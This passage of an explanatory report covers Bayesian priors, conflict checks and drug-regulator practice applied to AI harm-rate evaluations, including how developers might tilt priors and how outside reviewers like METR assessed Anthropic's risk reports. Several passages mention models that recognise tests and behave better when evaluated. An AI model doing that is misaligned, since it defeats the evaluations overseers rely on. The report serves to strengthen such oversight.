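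The check cannot show why the results differ. The new model may be more harmful, the new prompts may be harder, or the grader may be stricter. Running the older model on the new test would help separate these explanations. If the older model still produces about one harm per 1,000 prompts, the difference probably comes from the new model. If it now produces about 12, the difference probably comes from the prompts or the grader.

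Old evidence can also make a prior too pessimistic. A sceptic whose prior came from a model with 20 harmful replies in 1,000 would be surprised if a test of its successor found none. The successor may have improved, but it may also have learned to refuse the published prompts or to recognise a test. New prompts would give some evidence about whether it had learned to refuse the published ones, but less about whether it recognises tests.

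### Letting the data set the weight

A power prior with a fixed discount borrows the same amount from the old results whether or not they agree with the new ones. The FDA's draft guidance calls this static discounting. Other methods borrow less when the old and new results disagree, which the guidance calls dynamic discounting.

A mixture prior is the simplest dynamic method. It gives a weight $w$ to one prior and $1-w$ to another. Each weight represents the probability that its prior is the applicable one, so Bayes' theorem updates it. If the two priors gave the observed result probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, the first prior's new weight is

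$$w'=\frac{w\,m_1}{w\,m_1+(1-w)\,m_2}.$$

This calculation uses the probability of the exact result, not the tail. Starting with equal weights on the sceptic's and enthusiast's priors gives:

| Result | Probability under the sceptic's prior | Probability under the enthusiast's prior | New weights (sceptic / enthusiast) | Mixture's probability that the harm rate is below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
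| None yet | | | 50% / 50% | 51% |
| 4 harms in 328 | 9.4% | 0.9% | 91% / 9% | 3% |
| 0 harms in 520 | 2.5% | 83.3% | 3% / 97% | 99.3% |

The mixture is a poor substitute for reporting the two readers separately, because it quickly moves towards whichever reader made the better forecast. After the clean result, the claim has a probability of 99.3% under the mixture, but only 81.5% under the sceptic's prior and less than 95% even under the uniform prior.

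A mixture is more useful for protecting an analysis from an overconfident developer. It usually combines the developer's informative prior with a vague one, which is meant to take over if the data contradict the developer's. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024) studied such mixtures for normally distributed outcomes in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*. They found that the vague component's centre, spread, shape and weight, all of which the analyst must choose, strongly affected the results. A component that is too vague favours the developer's prior instead, because it spreads its probability too thinly over the possible results, a problem known as Lindley's paradox.

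For rare harms, even the standard uniform prior is too vague. In a mixture that gives the enthusiast's prior and the uniform prior 50% each, a result of 4 harms in 328 prompts increases the enthusiast's weight to 75%. Under the uniform prior, that result had a probability of only 1 in 329, the same as 300 harms. The enthusiast's weight would fall below 50% only with seven or more harms, which is over 20 times the rate the enthusiast expected. The sceptic's prior is a much better second component because it concentrates on harm rates that could plausibly occur.

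Weru and colleagues also recommend looking at the shape of the posterior. Two separate peaks suggest that the mixture has only partly resolved the conflict, and a single average would describe neither group of plausible values.

In *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), statisticians at the FDA, object that the starting weight of an ordinary mixture does not limit how much it borrows. Their alternative treats the starting weight as a maximum. It compares the observed result with the one that would agree best with the borrowed evidence, and the informative prior keeps the maximum weight only if the two match. With a maximum of 50%, this rule gives the enthusiast's prior a weight of about 1% after 4 harms in 328. The method formally assumes a prior without an infinite spike at zero, but the calculation still works here because there are only 329 possible results. The rule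 is equivalent to an ordinary mixture that gives the enthusiast's prior a starting weight of 0.35%, which means much of its caution comes from a low starting weight.

Three other dynamic methods build the discount into the prior in different ways:

- A hierarchical model, used earlier for groups of prompts, can pool results across model versions in the same way.
- A commensurate prior centres the new model's harm rate on the old one's and uses a further parameter to describe how close the two should be.
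- An elastic prior measures the agreement between old and new data, then widens the old data's prior by a chosen function of that measure.

All of these methods need extra settings. The FDA's draft guidance notes that analysts using dynamic methods must choose a measure of similarity and how quickly borrowing should fall as similarity declines. It adds that the flexibility of elastic priors can make it harder to justify a particular function. With only two model versions, a hierarchical or commensurate analysis has very little data for estimating how much versions differ, so the result will depend largely on the prior for that difference.

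The benefit can also be small. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) reports simulated trials that borrowed data between two diseases. With small samples and modest disagreement, a mixture performed about as well on average as a fixed power prior. The paper still recommends the mixture because it limits the damage from borrowing in the worst case. But that limit can be very loose. If the enthusiast's prior is mixed with the uniform prior, a clean result in 328 prompts would raise the weight on the enthusiast's prior to 99.6%. For most small safety evaluations, a fixed discount, both readers' posteriors and a conflict check would be easier to understand and harder to manipulate than a mixture.

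### When the check finds nothing

A small evaluation can rarely contradict the sceptic's prior. After 100 prompts with no harmful replies, the one-tailed probability under that prior is still 25%, and it does not drop below 5% until 343 prompts. The enthusiast's prior is easier to contradict, because a single harmful reply in the first 60 prompts would do it. But harmful replies may not appear in a short test. If the true harm rate were 1%, ten times what the enthusiast expects, a conflict would appear in only 26% of 100-prompt tests and 64% of 328-prompt tests.

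Penn warns that these checks usually lack the power for a yes-or-no decision, and has not yet measured how often the software's checks raise false alarms. The software reports five measures of conflict, but by default all five depend on the distance between the prior and the data relative to their spreads. Reporting several of them therefore does not provide several independent signs that the prior and the data agree.

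The check also finds no conflict if the prior and the data share an error. Agreement between them is therefore some evidence that the tests behind them measured the same thing, but not that they measured it correctly. Suppose an old model and a new one both have a true harm rate of 1%, and the same grader, used in both tests, misses nine in ten harmful replies. Both tests will measure about 0.1%, so a prior based on the first will predict the second well. The same problem arises if both models detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result.

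### Dropping the sceptic after the result

A developer could misuse the check by arguing that the data have refuted the sceptical prior and that the report should leave it out. For a clean result, the sceptical prior conflicts with the data at 343 prompts, but the sceptic does not accept the claim until 848. Anywhere between those numbers, a developer could cite the conflict to remove the only prior that was chosen because it takes strong evidence to overcome.

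A sceptic can be surprised by a result and still doubt the claim. The sceptic's posterior already accounts for the favourable result, so discarding the prior because of that result would count it twice. Theimer argues more generally that analysts should not build and test a model with the same data, because they will become overconfident in the outcome. Replacing the sceptical prior with the equal mixture after seeing the result would be just as misleading, since it would raise a probability of 81.5% to 99.3%.

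Analysts can avoid this problem by preparing for a conflict in advance. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes an earlier proposal by Evans and Jang, in which analysts set up a hierarchy of priors before seeing the data and move up the hierarchy until the conflict disappears. A developer could do this for its own prior by publishing a fallback prior with a heavier discount, along with the version of the check and the cutoff that would trigger the fallback. The sceptical prior needs no fallback, because its purpose is to show what a doubtful reader would conclude, even when the results surprise that reader.

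## What drug and device regulators accept

Drug regulators have accepted Bayesian methods in principle since 1998, when the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) issued E9, its guideline on trial statistics. The ICH writes common guidelines for regulators in many countries. Under E9, researchers may use Bayesian methods if their reasons are clear and the conclusions are "sufficiently robust". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) repeats this condition in its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026).

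The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010, according to a post by Witold, a contributor to Gelman's statistics blog. Its draft guidance for drugs and biological products came out only in January 2026. The statistician James Travis said in FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that sponsors (the companies and others that run trials) were proposing more Bayesian trials and needed to know what the agency expected.

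The FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods was still a draft on 5 June 2026, when Clinical Leader's newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) covered it, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. ICH's guideline on adaptive trials, which are modified according to interim results, was also unfinished in mid-2026. ICH had released a draft of it, E20, in June 2025 as *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*. At its June 2026 assembly, ICH adopted only one guideline in final form, on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

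Even a final version would not be binding. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and sponsors can propose another approach. Witold thinks companies still want guidance because trials are so expensive that predictable rules matter to them. Ji reads the draft as permitting Bayesian methods but also requiring sponsors to justify their success criteria and priors and evaluate the design in advance.

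### Three routes to a success criterion

The FDA describes the same kind of rule as the one used earlier for a harm rate. If $d$ is the true benefit of a treatment, the trial succeeds if

$$P(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c.$$

The sponsor must justify both $a$, the smallest benefit that counts, and $c$, the required probability. The first way to choose them is to calibrate the rule to the type I error rate. For a trial that aims to show superiority, the sponsor sets $a$ to zero and finds a $c$ at which a useless drug would succeed at most 2.5% of the time. The FDA considers this suitable for complex adaptive designs that do not combine several sources of evidence, and for priors that express a lack of information.

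Glo-BNHL, a trial of treatments for a rare childhood lymphoma, has a rule of this kind. About 30 patients a year are eligible worldwide, so the trial has no control group. As Lucinda Billingham explained at EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), the investigators count responses and update a Beta prior, as an evaluator would for a harm rate. After 15 patients, they continue with a treatment if the probability that its response rate exceeds the target is above 80%. After 30, they require 95%. They also checked how often the rule would pass a treatment whose response rate is below the target.

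Calibration has an odd effect on sceptical and enthusiastic priors. The results below are for a trial with 90% power, a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a single analysis at the end. Each prior has 25.7% of the trial's weight, as in the 1994 formula.

| Prior | Useless drugs that pass if *c* is 97.5% | Power if *c* is 97.5% | Value of *c* that lets 2.5% of useless drugs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1.4% | 85% | 96.0% |
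| Reference | 2.5% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Enthusiastic | 8.6% | 97% | 99.4% |

If the sponsor uses the calibrated value in the last column, the same trials lead to approval under all three priors, namely those with an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The prior still affects the reported probability but not the decision.

The second route is to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, and the posterior probability that the drug works is 98%, there is a 2% probability that it does not. The sponsor and the FDA can then discuss whether 2% is low enough for the disease in question. This route suits analyses that borrow earlier evidence, but the result depends heavily on the prior. One commenter on Witold's post objected that the 2% is a state of belief, not the chance that the drug fails. A reply pointed out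 that analysts choose the model for the data as well as the prior. In an AI evaluation, wrongly assuming that the prompts are independent could distort the posterior probability as much as a bad prior.

The third route takes the consequences of a decision into account. In the simplest version, the sponsor raises $a$ until the benefit would outweigh the drug's risks. In a fuller version, the sponsor assigns one loss to approving an ineffective drug and another to rejecting an effective one, then chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss. The cost ratio used earlier to set the required probability for a safety claim is a small example of this. Witold was pleased that the draft included decision theory, but doubted that a single paragraph on it was enough to design a trial.

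### When the FDA would use each prior

The FDA describes a sceptical prior as one that assigns low probability to very large effects. It suggests that such a prior might be appropriate when several closely related drugs have already failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to offer more than a small improvement over an existing one, which would make a dramatic result suspicious. The agency acknowledges that sceptical priors have not been standard in drug development.

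The first situation has a close parallel in AI. If a developer's last three models passed its own tests and then produced harmful replies in use, a reviewer would have the same reason to start out sceptical of the fourth.

The FDA also gives the two priors the roles they had in the 1994 method for stopping a trial. It accepts sceptical priors as an alternative to changing the decision rule when a trial might stop early for success. It accepts enthusiastic priors as a guard against stopping early for futility, when success looks unlikely. Speakers at EMA's workshop gave the same advice. Halfway through a trial with the standard priors, someone with the enthusiastic prior would still think a benefit more likely than not unless the estimate was more than about 1.2 standard errors below zero.

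In the draft, the FDA expects sponsors to plan sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors, especially when the main prior is informative. It does not ask for a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior together in a final analysis, but the pair would fit this expectation if the sponsor could defend both as reasonable.

### What sponsors must put in writing

The FDA wants the plan early enough to comment on it before the trial begins. Its short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), repeats the point. The plan should contain:

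- the exact prior, the assumptions and data behind it, and the reasons for leaving out any source
- the prior's influence on the result, for example its effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes
- the values of $a$ and $c$ for every main outcome, and for every interim analysis at which the trial could stop for success
- the planned response to a conflict between the prior and the data
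- simulations of how the design would perform, with the code

After the trial, the sponsor reports whether the result met the criterion and how the result changes under other priors. If the main analysis borrowed evidence, the report should include results with different amounts of borrowing. The FDA also asks for the software version and the seeds for any analyses that rely on random sampling, so its reviewers can reproduce the numbers.

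The simulation results depend on what is assumed about the treatment's true effect, so the FDA separates the analysis prior from the design prior (the fitting and sampling priors described earlier). It recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. In the running example, an evaluation of 848 independent prompts can satisfy the sceptic only if there are no harmful replies. The probability of that is 80% if the true harm rate is drawn from the enthusiast's prior, but 1% if it is drawn from the sceptic's. A developer that quoted only the 80% would be justifying the size of its test by assuming that its model was probably safe.

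### Two cases of borrowing

REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria, prevents repeated infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of its late-stage, placebo-controlled trial combined the results with those of an earlier placebo-controlled trial. The FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022 and now presents it as an example of borrowing. The earlier trial was unusually relevant because it tested the same product for the same purpose, whereas two versions of an AI model rarely have that much in common.

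The DINAMO trial tested the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin in children and adolescents. Blood sugar varied more than expected between patients, so the trial risked being too small. The investigators added a Bayesian analysis that borrowed data from adults, adjusted for differences in exposure to the drug, and they limited the prior's effective sample size. According to figures presented at EMA's workshop, empagliflozin lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.945 percentage points and had a probability above 99.9% of beating placebo. Linagliptin lowered it by 0.514 points, with a 98.2% probability of beating placebo.

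Borrowing adult data made little difference to the verdict on empagliflozin, which had already passed the conventional test. Linagliptin had failed that test, so the conclusion that it works in children depends on accepting that the adult results apply to them. Without that assumption, the trial is inconclusive. Travis told the workshop that children on placebo had responded differently from adults, and that the hardest decision is how much to borrow. The FDA warns that adult data used at full weight would often meet the success criterion before any child had enrolled, and would then overwhelm the results of the children's trial.

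Regulators have also refused to let sponsors borrow data from other trials. One sponsor running several trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, wanted to share control patients between them to estimate survival. Tobias Mielke told EMA's workshop that regulators rejected this as a main analysis because the patients might differ between trials, they might receive different drugs after their cancer progressed, and false positives could rise. One commenter on Witold's post believes this is usual, and that when people say the FDA rejected Bayesian methods, it had often rejected the borrowed data.

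### The dispute over type I error

Conventional regulation limits how often a useless drug succeeds, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The justification is that a sponsor's belief can be wrong and patients bear the consequences. At EMA's workshop, Annette Kopp-Schneider of the German Cancer Research Center added a mathematical argument. Many simple trials have a uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest possible power at every true effect for a given type I error rate. In those trials, borrowing outside information cannot increase power without also raising the type I error rate.

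In the table above, for example, the enthusiastic prior has a power of 97% when $c$ is 97.5%, compared with 90% for the reference prior. But it also accepts 8.6% of useless drugs. A conventional test with that error rate would have the same power, because both tests accept any estimate more than 1.36 standard errors above zero. The extra power comes entirely from this lower threshold, and calibration would remove it.

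Nicky Best, who spoke for the European drug industry, drew a different conclusion from the same mathematics. Best argued that if strict calibration removes the benefit of prior evidence, it is the wrong standard for a trial designed to use that evidence. Best suggested averaging the type I error rate over the values plausible for the trial.

The FDA recommends against using the rise in type I error to measure how much evidence a sponsor has borrowed, and gives two reasons. First, a sponsor who borrows evidence of a benefit assumes that the evidence is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the borrowing by what would happen if there were no benefit. Second, dynamic methods borrow less when the new results are close to zero, so the type I error rate doesn't fully measure their influence.

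The second reason is sound but does not apply to a fixed discount. The first is persuasive only to someone who shares the prior. A regulator who suspects that the prior is wrong has good reason to ask what would happen if it were.

Whether a relaxed error rate is worth accepting depends on how many treatments work. Suppose 1,000 treatments go through trials like the one in the table, and each has either the target effect or no effect. If 900 of them work, regulators who switch from the reference prior to the enthusiastic one approve 63 more useful treatments and 6 more useless ones. If only 100 work, they approve 7 more useful treatments and 55 more useless ones. The argument about error rates is therefore largely about whether the prior is right. The FDA recognises this when it suggests calculating the share of positive conclusions that would be correct under a given prior.

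Claims that borrowing raises power without raising the error rate need checking. Another presentation at EMA's workshop proposed borrowing between heart-disease trials to study deaths, which are too rare for one trial to measure well. It reported that power rose from about 50% to about 79% with no increase in type I error. This seems to contradict Kopp-Schneider, probably because the error calculation assumed that the drug was useless in every trial, so the borrowed results would usually be unfavourable too. If the drug worked in the other trials but not in the new one, borrowing would produce more false positives.

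Some critics reject the concept of a type I error. A commenter on Witold's post argued that such an error can never happen because no treatment has an effect of exactly zero. Another replied that trials could use a one-sided test, which starts from the assumption that the drug is not acceptable. The first objection does not apply to a safety threshold, because a model with a harm rate above 0.5% can still pass a test.

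### Comments on the draft

Drug companies mostly welcomed the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods but wanted less paperwork and a wider scope. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that two trade groups, PhRMA and BIO, feared the FDA's demands would discourage sponsors from using these methods. Both also wanted the agency to make clear that the methods can be used beyond children's trials and rare diseases. BIO asked when sponsors must calibrate to the type I error rate.

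PhRMA argued that noninformative priors contain few assumptions, so sponsors have less to justify. This argument may hold for a large drug trial, but it fails for rare harms, where the Jeffreys and uniform priors led to opposite verdicts on the same 520 clean prompts. The FDA cautions that such priors can favour values that everyone knows are unlikely, and can have a large effect when data are scarce.

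Other comments asked for stricter or clearer rules. The American Academy of Pediatrics did not want sponsors to treat all children alike, because adult data may be relevant to a teenager but much less relevant to a small child. The drug company EMD Serono suggested that sponsors who do not calibrate to type I error should state in advance how often they expect to look at interim results. The same rule would suit AI evaluators who score replies as they arrive. According to Al-Faruque, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy warned that sponsors cannot always hand over raw data or algorithms, a difficulty that AI developers could also raise.

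### The European position

EMA has not yet decided what it will accept. In a concept paper released for comment at the end of January 2026, it lists the questions for a later document: when sponsors must justify using Bayesian methods, how to define success, how much weight a prior may carry, and what could replace the type I error rate when a sponsor borrows information. It plans to publish a draft of that document in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

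A commenter on Witold's post says the FDA treats Bayesian inference as a coherent framework, while EMA still treats it as something that needs special justification. That may exaggerate the difference, since the FDA also demands strong justification for borrowing. But participants at EMA's workshop discussed a Bayesian result that the FDA had accepted and EMA had not, apparently because the two agencies trusted the prior information to different degrees.

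EMA is considering "tipping point" analyses, an idea in the concept paper that is close to reverse-Bayes analysis. The sponsor finds the priors that would just satisfy the success criterion, then asks whether they are plausible. The method works well when evaluators borrow results from an older AI model. Suppose the older model gave one harmful reply to 1,000 prompts, the new one gives none to 300, and the prior is uniform. Without borrowing, the probability that the new model's harm rate is below 0.5% is 78%. If each old reply counts as a tenth of a new one, the probability is 84%. It reaches 95% only when each old reply counts for about 47% of a new one.

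Readers can then argue about a single number. The earlier calculation assumed that harm rates typically change by 0.3 percentage points between versions. It gave a weight of only 10%, so the claim would need much better evidence that the two models are alike.

EMA also notes that sponsors might use the same prior information more than once. An AI developer could easily do this by citing one large evaluation in support of every later model. If the results for those models are then compared or pooled, the old evaluation counts several times, and some of their apparent agreement comes from the shared prior.

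### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators could adopt most of the FDA's documentation list unchanged. They can state in advance the criterion, the priors and what they will do if the data conflict with those priors, and a harm-rate test is far easier to simulate than a drug trial. They would also benefit from asking, as the FDA does, whether a trial that borrows earlier data will still collect enough new data to judge safety. A developer that relies on an older model's results and tests the new model on only a few prompts has fewer chances to notice a kind of harm that the older model never produced.

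For a safety claim, the type I error rate is the probability of passing a model whose harm rate is at the threshold. It is worth reporting with the two posterior probabilities because it immediately shows when a prior is permissive. In the running example, the shortest test a model can pass with a clean result under each prior has the following error rates.

| Prior | Clean prompts needed | Chance of passing a model with a 0.5% harm rate | Chance of passing a model with a 2% harm rate |
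|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 848 | 1.4% | Almost zero |
| Uniform | 597 | 5.0% | Almost zero |
| Enthusiastic | 17 | 92% | 71% |

The test that satisfies someone with an enthusiastic prior would pass most models that are four times worse than the threshold. The FDA's objection that it is inconsistent to judge a prior by assuming it is wrong matters little here, because the readers of a developer's safety report often doubt the developer's prior. Under the drug regulators' usual 2.5% limit on false positives, an evaluation would need at least 736 prompts with no failures, whichever prior the developer chose.

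The main feature of drug regulation that AI evaluation lacks is review of the prior before the trial. A drug sponsor can show the FDA its prior before the first patient enrols, and the agency can object to it and later refuse approval. AI developers usually choose their own tests, thresholds and release dates. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides some outside review. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define an acceptable level of risk in advance and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. By then the developer has seen its evaluation results, so a regulator could not object to the prior before the results were known. In the United States, NIST's AI 800-3 can help evaluators decide which quantity they are estimating, but it is voluntary guidance and NIST does not license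 models.

The pace of AI releases is another obstacle. The FDA tells sponsors to allow time to agree on a prior with the agency, which is reasonable for a trial that will last years. A developer that releases several models a year could not negotiate a new prior for each one, but it could agree on a general rule and apply it to every release. The rule might set a fixed sceptical prior for each kind of harm and a maximum weight for results from the previous model.

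## Priors chosen to favour the developer

A developer gains when an evaluation finds its model safe, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. It holds most of the results from earlier models, and it often writes the prompts, runs the test and publishes the report. Choosing the priors gives it one more way to influence the result, and readers who see only the final probability cannot tell how much the priors affected it.

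Medical research has long had this conflict of interest. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled comparisons of company-funded studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways. Favourable conclusions were 34% more common in the company-funded studies (95% interval 19% to 51%), and standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, since companies prefer to fund trials of products that already look promising. But the conclusions of company-funded studies also agreed less often with their own results, which suggests that part of the problem is in how results are interpreted, which a prior would affect.

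### How an outside evaluator read a developer's evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had cited a staff survey with a small sample, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the results of its own tests. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipated Anthropic's revisions,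 still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The two organisations disagreed more sharply about the August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) paraphrases the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy as capabilities advancing, or being expected to advance, twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold.

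*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's main benchmark analysis, which includes later models, gave about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On that analysis, the true figure is roughly as likely to be above two as below it. If a claim had to be 95% probable to be accepted, neither "below two" nor "above two" would qualify, so the outcome depends on which of them somebody has to prove.

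None of this shows bad faith, and Anthropic gave METR the access that made the criticism possible. But the company also controlled what readers could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of a separate review of the August report's section on misalignment. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions.

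### Ways to tilt the result

In the running example, the enthusiast's prior is Beta(0.1, 99.9), which gives the claim "the harm rate is below 0.5%" a probability of 94.1%. Suppose the developer instead uses Beta(0.1, 199.9), which adds 100 imaginary harmless replies and lowers the mean from 0.1% to 0.05%. This seemingly minor change raises the claim's prior probability to 97.6%, so the claim meets a 95% criterion before anyone runs a prompt. Any prior of this form worth more than about 116 prompts does the same. Readers can spot the problem if the report gives the claim's prior probability next to the required probability.

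The developer could get the extra 100 harmless replies by borrowing data only from favourable tests. Suppose it has run three earlier tests of 1,000 prompts each, which produced one, zero and nine harmful replies, and it gives each test a tenth of its full weight.

| Tests borrowed | Prior | Prior probability of the claim | Clean prompts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test with one harm | Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 94% | 17 |
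| The tests with one harm and none | Beta(0.1, 199.9) | 98% | 0 |
| All three | Beta(1, 299) | 78% | 299 |

The developer may have a good reason to leave out the third test, such as a faulty grader. Reviewers should check whether the same reason also applies to either of the other two.

A developer can also inflate a prior by discounting old data too little. If it borrows only the test with one harm but counts each old reply as a quarter of a new one instead of a tenth, the prior probability rises to 95.3%, and at full weight it rises to 99.3%. Reviewers should compare the prior's effective sample size with the size of the new test, and ask what evidence about the two models supports the discount.

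A developer who chooses the prior after seeing the data may need only a very small change to meet the requirement. After one harmful reply in 520 prompts, making the enthusiast's prior worth 120 prompts instead of 100 raises the probability of the claim from 94.6% to 95.1%, just past the requirement. Nobody could tell from the prior alone that the developer had picked 120 for this reason. The signs of such a choice are the lack of a dated record, an oddly specific weight, or a prior mean that matches the observed rate.

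A developer that agrees to report a sceptical prior can still choose one that is only mildly sceptical. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%, half that of the original sceptical prior, and it raises the probability of the claim after 520 clean prompts from 81.5% to 95.5%. The developer can then say that even a sceptic accepts the claim. A prior can also favour the developer without having a lower mean. Beta(0.2, 9.8) has the same 2% mean as the original sceptical prior but is worth only 10 prompts. It gives the claim a probability of 59% before the test, and about 200 clean prompts raise that to 95%.

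An extreme sceptic can be the easiest reader to persuade. A reader who gives a 9% probability to a harm rate of zero and 91% to a harm rate of 50% sounds at least as doubtful as the original sceptic, who also starts at about 9%. But each clean prompt halves the odds of the 50% rate, so eight clean prompts raise the probability of the claim to 96%. To expose this, the report has to state how many clean prompts each reader would need.

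A developer may also present a prior that is sceptical of danger as a cautious one, as with the uplift prior centred on zero. The same can happen with harm rates. Suppose a developer promises to treat its model as unsafe only if the enthusiast, who doubts the danger, becomes 95% sure that the harm rate is above 0.5%. After 4 harmful replies to 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2%, the enthusiast is only 85% sure. The developer could then report that a rigorous analysis had failed to show a problem, although the observed rate was more than twice the threshold. Reviewers should ask what the developer would conclude if the evaluation produced no data. If it would conclude that the model is safe, the prior or the default favours the developer.

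The developer can also keep the same priors and loosen its criterion. After 520 clean prompts, the original sceptic is 95.8% sure that the harm rate is below 0.8%, so a developer that had planned to claim a rate below 0.5% could claim 0.8% instead. It could also keep the 0.5% claim by lowering the required probability from 95% to 80%. Readers can easily spot either change if the developer published its earlier criterion, but otherwise they have almost no way to detect it.

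Reusing old data is harder to notice, because each analysis can look reasonable by itself. Suppose a developer discounts an old test with 1,000 clean prompts to count as 100, and adds it to the uniform prior for each of three new models. Each model then gives 100 clean replies. If the developer pools the three analyses to make a claim about the whole family, it has 300 new clean replies and appears to have 300 old ones. This gives a 95.1% probability that the failure rate is below 0.5%, compared with 86.6% if the old test is counted only once. A reviewer can find the error only if every report identifies the data sets behind its prior.

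### Which safeguards work

Registering the priors before the test prevents the developer from adjusting them to the result. It doesn't make them reasonable, since a developer could register Beta(0.1, 199.9) and follow its plan. Registration also fails if the developer already knows roughly what the test will show. AI developers can run a test privately as often as they like, whereas a drug company cannot secretly repeat a large trial. A model with a harm rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of giving 597 clean replies in a row, which is enough to pass under the uniform prior. If the developer runs ten such tests with different prompts and reports the best, the chance that the reported test is clean rises to about 40%. The register therefore has to list every planned test, and someone else should withhold the prompts from the developer until the plan is public.

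The FDA asks for stronger safeguards against selective borrowing. Sponsors should set the criteria for including sources before they search for them, give reasons for leaving any out, evaluate any evidence that suggests scepticism, and explain how they avoided picking favourable studies. The FDA adds that deciding how to borrow while still blinded to the results of the trials in question can help.

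In the example with three old tests, these rules would reveal the unfavourable one if reviewers knew it existed. Drug regulators can often check because many trials appear in public registries, but no comparable registry covers a developer's internal tests. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Relying on a list of excluded sources requires the same assumption, though knowingly omitting a source would at least be a lie if the list came with a signed statement that it was complete.

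Capping the prior's weight does not limit how strongly the prior favours the developer's claim. If a rule caps the weight at a quarter of the planned test size, a test of 520 prompts allows a weight of 130, and a Beta(0.1, 129.9) prior gives the claim a probability above 95% before any testing. A second cap, on the prior probability of the claim, would rule out this example. The developer could still choose the permitted prior that needs the fewest clean prompts, so a minimum test size is a useful third limit.

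Reporting the prior probability of the claim takes almost no effort and exposes the worst cases. At 94.1%, the odds are about 16 to 1, and a 95% criterion requires 19 to 1, so the data need to improve the odds by only about a fifth. But a low prior probability can make a prior look stricter than it is, as with the sceptic who needed only eight prompts, so the number of clean prompts required should be reported as well.

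Publishing the counts protects readers better than any rule about priors. Given "0 harmful replies in 520 prompts, in families of 25", anyone can apply their own prior and correction for related prompts instead of relying on the developer's choice. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence was that it could help competitors. That may be a good reason to withhold details of how the company trains models, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a count of harmful replies. Outsiders still need to examine a sample of the prompts and the grading, because the counts don't show whether the prompts were easy or the grader lenient.

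The remaining safeguard is to have someone other than the developer set the sceptical prior. This directly addresses the risk that the developer will choose one that is too weak, which disclosure does not prevent. In their review for health technology assessment, Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish between sponsors, investigators, reviewers and consumers, and argue that each group has its own requirements. A developer is poorly placed to represent a doubtful consumer. But an outsider is independent only if the developer cannot veto their choice or hire someone more agreeable next time.

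### One prior for the regulator and one for the sponsor

A proposal for clinical trials divides the two priors between the two sides. Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial*, consider a trial that compares a new treatment with a control. The regulator approves one prior, $\pi_e$, and the trial can declare the treatment effective only under that prior. The sponsor chooses another, $\pi_f$, which determines when to give up. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$ are the success rates with the new treatment and the control, and $\Delta$ is the smallest improvement that matters, the trial stops for success when

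$$P_{\pi_e}(\theta_1 - \theta_0 > \Delta \mid \text{data}) \ge 1-\varepsilon_e$$

and for futility when

$$P_{\pi_f}(\theta_1 - \theta_0 \ge 0 \mid \text{data}) < \varepsilon_f.$$

The regulator sets $\varepsilon_e$, the risk of a false success it will tolerate. The sponsor is more concerned with $\varepsilon_f$, the risk of abandoning a treatment that works. Arjas and Gasbarra suggest that $\pi_e$ might be sceptical and $\pi_f$ enthusiastic, as in the 1994 method for stopping trials, but they specify who is responsible for each.

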